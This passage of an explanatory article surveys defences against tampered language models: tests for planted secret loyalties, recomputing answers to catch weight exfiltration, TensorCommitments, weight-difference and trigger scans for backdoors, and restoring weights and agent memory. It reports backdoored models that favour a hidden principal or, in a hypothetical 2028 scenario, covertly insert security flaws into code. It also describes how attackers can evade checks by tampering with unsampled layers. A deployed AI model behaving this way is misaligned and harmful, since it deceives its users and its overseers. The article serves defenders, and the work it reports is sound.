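Even the bottom row is hard to interpret, because the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with Petri, more than the trained version did. An auditor therefore needs a comparison, such as the same test with other politicians' names. With the scripted techniques, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour 18% of the time for the target politician and 4–8% of the time for four others.

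Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible combination of principal and condition in this way, but they consider a brute-force search too expensive. Testing 50 principals under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations. A large AI company could probably afford that, but the search can only work if the right pair is on the list, which is the bigger difficulty.

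Checking the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the harmful examples with ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random samples were. When 12.5% of the data was harmful, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were harmful. At 3.125%, one of the three top-rated samples was harmful, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But this check requires the training data, and an intruder who trains a copy privately and overwrites the checkpoint leaves the operator none to inspect.

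The audits would probably do somewhat better against a broader loyalty, because the trained behaviour was so narrow that it often failed to appear even when Petri was told exactly what to look for. Lamerton and Roger also didn't try methods that examine a model's internal state, though they cite earlier work in which a simple classifier reading that state detected planted backdoors.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, proposes five directions for research: building test models with broader loyalties, measuring how well existing defences find secret loyalties, working out which ways of planting them are practical, protecting the monitoring systems themselves, and detecting and removing a loyalty without knowing its trigger. The authors think it helps defenders to know what kind of target a loyalty has, since an auditor can check whether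 a model treats one person or company differently from comparable ones.

The paper also mentions xAI's Grok 4, a deployed model that in July 2025 looked up Elon Musk's stated opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended. An auditor who found such behaviour would still have to work out whether anyone had put it there on purpose.

### Recomputing answers on a trusted machine

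An operator can also check whether the approved model produced the answers that users received. The operator does not have to guess what triggers the hidden behaviour, because the check uses real questions, including any that triggered it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for detecting theft of a model's weights. It targets an intruder who controls the model server and smuggles out the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a few bits at a time. A separate log records each question and answer with the model version, the code version and the seed, the number that determines the server's "random" choices of token. An isolated machine with a trusted copy of the model then recomputes a random sample of the answers and reports discrepancies.

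The same model, given the same question and seed, can give different answers, because graphics chips add long lists of numbers in varying orders and rounding makes the totals differ slightly. In the researchers' experiments, this left the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions. The checker therefore has to allow small deviations without letting an attacker use them to avoid detection.

Suppose the model gives "three" a probability of 0.62, "five" 0.30 and "ten" 0.08 as the next token. One common way to choose a token is to lay these probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and use the seed to pick a point on the line. If the point is 0.619, the token is "three". A tiny rounding difference could move the boundary from 0.62 to 0.618 and change the token to "five", so the checker accepts either. "Ten" begins at 0.92, too far from 0.619 for a rounding difference to produce it, so the checker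 flags that token.

The checker already has the whole answer, so it can examine every position in one pass instead of generating the tokens one by one. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently. The checker can also recompute only a small sample of answers if the tampering is common. If an intruder has altered 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 will include at least one altered answer about 95% of the time.

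On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models tested, the check limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the information that the answers could otherwise carry. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The false-alarm rate is given as below 1% in the paper's abstract but as 0.01% in its list of contributions. If the rate is per token, reviewers would face up to three false alarms in every 300-token answer at the first rate, and about one in every 33 answers at the second.

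These figures measure protection against theft. The best evidence on tampering comes from work that Karvonen and others published at about the same time, which Rinberg and colleagues summarise. Within 300 tokens, the same scoring method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a copy whose weights had been rounded to four bits. But rounding changes nearly every weight, whereas a backdoor in seven neurons would produce no discrepancy until somebody used its trigger. The answer should then differ sharply from the trusted copy's.

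Recomputation should also catch tampering that a hash of the weights misses, such as GPUBreach's altered library or BlockJack's swap of one customer's context for another's, if the trusted machine doesn't have the same fault. It wouldn't detect a backdoor already in the approved model, because the trusted copy would give the same bad answer. It would also miss an altered system prompt if the checker reuses the altered text from the log, so the checker has to rebuild the prompt from the approved version.

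The method also depends on a log that an intruder can't edit and a sample that nobody can predict. An intruder who knew which answers the checker would recompute could alter only the others.

### Checking without running the model

A customer who rents a model from a cloud company may not have the hardware to recompute its results. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the server provides evidence the customer can check without a GPU.

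As the server computes an answer, it also computes a commitment, a short cryptographic tag that binds it to all the intermediate results from the model's layers. The customer chooses which results to inspect only after the server has computed the tag. The server must reveal those results with a proof that they match the tag, and the customer recomputes them from the published weights. If the server changed the results after learning the customer's choice, the proof would fail.

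The researchers compared this with three earlier methods on LLaMA2-13B, where an ordinary answer took about ten seconds. zkLLM produces a mathematical proof of the entire computation. TOPLOC requires the customer to run the model again and compare a summary of the last layer's results. SVIP trains a separate program to recognise tampering.

| Method | Extra time for the server | Time to check | GPU memory needed to check | Attacks detected |
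|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 803 s | 3.95 s | None | 100% |
| TOPLOC | 0.141 s | 0.081 s | 71 GB | 82.6% |
| SVIP | 0.002 s | 0.006 s | 1.4 GB | 67% |
| TensorCommitments | 0.099 s | 0.012 s | None | 96.0% |

The attacks included adding noise to the weights or intermediate results, altering prompts, and substituting a cheaper model for the promised one. TensorCommitments detected layer skipping 99% of the time and the replacement of part of the model with a rough approximation 92% of the time.

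The customer inspects only a sample, so the arithmetic of random testing returns. Suppose an attacker has corrupted a fraction ρ of the numbers in one layer, the customer inspects that layer with probability s, and the customer then checks k numbers in it. The chance of catching the attack is at least about

s × (1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ).

If ρ is 1%, s is one half and k is 100, this comes to about 32%. The customer can raise it by checking more.

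By default, the method concentrates on the layers that most affect the output, so an attacker who knows this can tamper only with the others. When Baser and colleagues tested such attacks, all of them escaped detection, but only 4% also changed the answer. When the customer chose layers at random instead, about 20% of attacks escaped and 11% also changed the answer. They suggest combining the two approaches.

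A customer needs the correct weights to run these checks, so the method suits open models on rented machines much better than closed models. Baser and colleagues also say that the method doesn't prove the whole computation correct, since tampering can go undetected if it is in a layer the customer never samples or stays within the allowance for rounding.

### Examining a suspect model's weights

If recomputation or a user's complaint points to the model, an investigator can look for the change in the weights, which is far easier with a clean copy. Tanveer subtracted the clean weights from the altered ones, measured how much each row had changed, and flagged rows whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average.

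A short behavioural test can miss an edit that is obvious when the altered model is compared with the original. The backdoor in the Phi-2 model left its top predictions on eight test prompts unchanged, but the comparison showed that the most altered row of weights was a 226-standard-deviation outlier. It also identified the two blocks of weights that contained the change.

Unusual differences in a model's weights are weak evidence of malice. Tanveer fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 3B with a backdoor and another without. Both had changes in the same number of weight blocks, and their largest outliers were almost equal, at 14.6 and 14.1 standard deviations. An operator who never fine-tunes its model can treat any difference as a problem and detect it with a hash. An operator who does fine-tune should compare the suspect checkpoint with its own last approved version instead of the public original,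 so that its own training doesn't hide an intruder's changes.

An attacker could try to keep the edit small enough to avoid the outlier test. Tanveer tried this and similar disguises in nine completed runs, and none produced the full target output. This result is mildly encouraging, but the runs covered only a few ways of hiding an edit, and other attackers may do better.

Without a clean copy of the model, an investigator has to find the backdoor by triggering it. Tanveer's scanner feeds the model rare and special tokens one at a time and looks for output resembling an action, such as a command to download a file, but never carries the action out. In one model it found a token that produced a request to open Notepad, and in another, six tokens that each produced a request to open the calculator.

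The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious. It also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious. The "backdoored" label is useful because no clean model received it, but an operator can learn almost nothing from the "suspicious" label. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these same models, so the scanner may do worse on new ones.

The scanner gives its stronger verdict only to models that request an action, so a model that praises Company X on cue would not receive it. Its search through single rare tokens is also unlikely to find an ordinary trigger phrase such as "please answer precisely".

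Tanveer also tried to get models to leak what they had learned. A model fine-tuned with a backdoor output its hidden target phrase in 31 of 39 attempts, but never the trigger. A model whose backdoor was inserted by direct editing output neither. Failure to find a leak is therefore weak evidence that an intruder has not edited a model directly.

### Restoring the system

Once the operator has good reason to suspect tampering, the first step is to limit further harm. Disconnecting the assistant's tools and withdrawing its credentials stops it from sending emails or approving payments before anyone knows which part has changed. Staff can use an ordinary search page in the meantime.

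Restarting the server undoes a change to the loaded model but also destroys the evidence. Before restarting, the operator should save the current prompt, settings, documents, agent memory and logs, as well as the contents of the GPU's memory if possible.

The next step is to compare every part of the system with a trusted copy. Stopping at the first altered part is risky, since an intruder who could write to one part may have written to others.

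| Part | What to compare it with | How to restore it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights and adapters | The approved checkpoint and its hash | Copy the approved files back | A backdoor that was there at approval |
| Loaded copy | The stored checkpoint | Restart on a clean machine | The flaw that let the intruder reach the memory |
| Prompt, settings, template and tokenizer | The last approved versions | Load those versions | A harmful change that a reviewer missed |
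| Tools and the host's code | The signed releases | Reinstall them | A malicious update from a tool's publisher |
| Retrieval store | The source documents | Correct the sources and rebuild | False text in a source nobody checked |
| Agent memory | Often nothing | Review, roll back or delete | Copies of the false entry in later notes |

The trusted copies must come from a location the intruder couldn't write to. A backup made after the break-in may contain the same change, and so may a reference file on the same server. The investigator therefore needs to know when the first unauthorised change was made, and should look for earlier changes even after finding an obvious one.

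Credentials need replacing too, including the secret keys that agents use and any key that signs models or prompts. Malware needs removing first, because the intruder will also get any new passwords that staff set on an infected computer. Resetting one person's access may not be enough, since the Binance attackers came back through a colleague.

After restoring everything, the operator can repeat the questions that exposed the problem, including any known trigger. Banerjee and Aarne describe a further approach called AI control, in which operators assume they may never be certain a model is clean and use monitoring to block harmful actions as they happen. An operator could, for instance, let a restored assistant answer questions for some weeks before allowing it to make payments again.

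### Why memory is harder to clean than weights

Weights can be reloaded quickly because they have an approved version and don't change between releases. Agent memory is harder to restore because it changes legitimately all day and usually has no approved version.

Suppose an agent saves 200 notes a day and stores a false email address for a colleague on 1 March. By the time the company discovers this on 10 April, the agent has saved about 8,000 newer notes. Restoring the February backup would remove the false address but also thousands of useful notes. Reading all 8,000 at ten seconds each would take about 22 hours, and a reader couldn't tell a false address from a real one just by looking.

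The false address may also survive in other notes that the agent copied it into, as in the *MemoryDojo* tests. An investigator could trace these copies if the host had recorded which notes the agent read before writing each new one, but current agents lack reliable records of this kind. Even with such records, if the agent had read a note in hundreds of sessions, the investigator would have to treat hundreds of other notes as suspect, most of them harmless.

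A middle course is to keep the newer notes but treat them as unconfirmed. The agent could still use a preference for morning meetings, where a mistake would do little harm, but ask the user to confirm any address or bank account saved since 1 March before relying on it. This spreads the checking over many users and limits it to notes that somebody still needs. It doesn't catch false information that the user would also accept, such as an invented company rule.

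Document stores fall somewhere between weights and memory, because the operator can rebuild them but may first have to check thousands of sources.

### Finding out which answers were affected

Restoring the system does not help an employee who has already moved a pension on the assistant's advice. To find such people, the operator needs to know which version of each part of the system produced each answer. The log that Rinberg and colleagues describe would record this for the model and the code. It should also include the prompt, the retrieved passages and the memory entries that the model read.

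With that log, the operator can recompute old answers on the clean model and look for differences. This works best for a triggered backdoor, because the answers match closely except where the trigger fired, so the operator might have only a short list to read even from 500,000 logged answers. A changed system prompt takes more work, because one added sentence can slightly alter the wording of thousands of answers unrelated to the attacker's aim. Somebody then has to compare the answers' meaning, perhaps with another model's help. Planted passages are the simplest case, since the operator can search the log for every answer that used one.

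The operator then has to correct the results of the assistant's answers, such as emails sent to the wrong address or contracts the assistant changed. Logs from the other software involved are often more useful for this than the assistant's own logs.

In a hypothetical scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence operatives poison the training data of a coding agent that writes most new American software. The agent adds subtle security flaws only when it recognises American code, and rarely enough that they look like ordinary mistakes. Its developer discovers the tampering nine months later. Companies and the government then have to treat every system updated in those months as compromised, and rewrite years of software because they can't tell safe code from poisoned code. Good logs would identify which code the agent had written, but rerunning its work would not isolate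 the flaws, because the poison entered during training and there is no clean copy of the model to compare with. An older model would write different code throughout.
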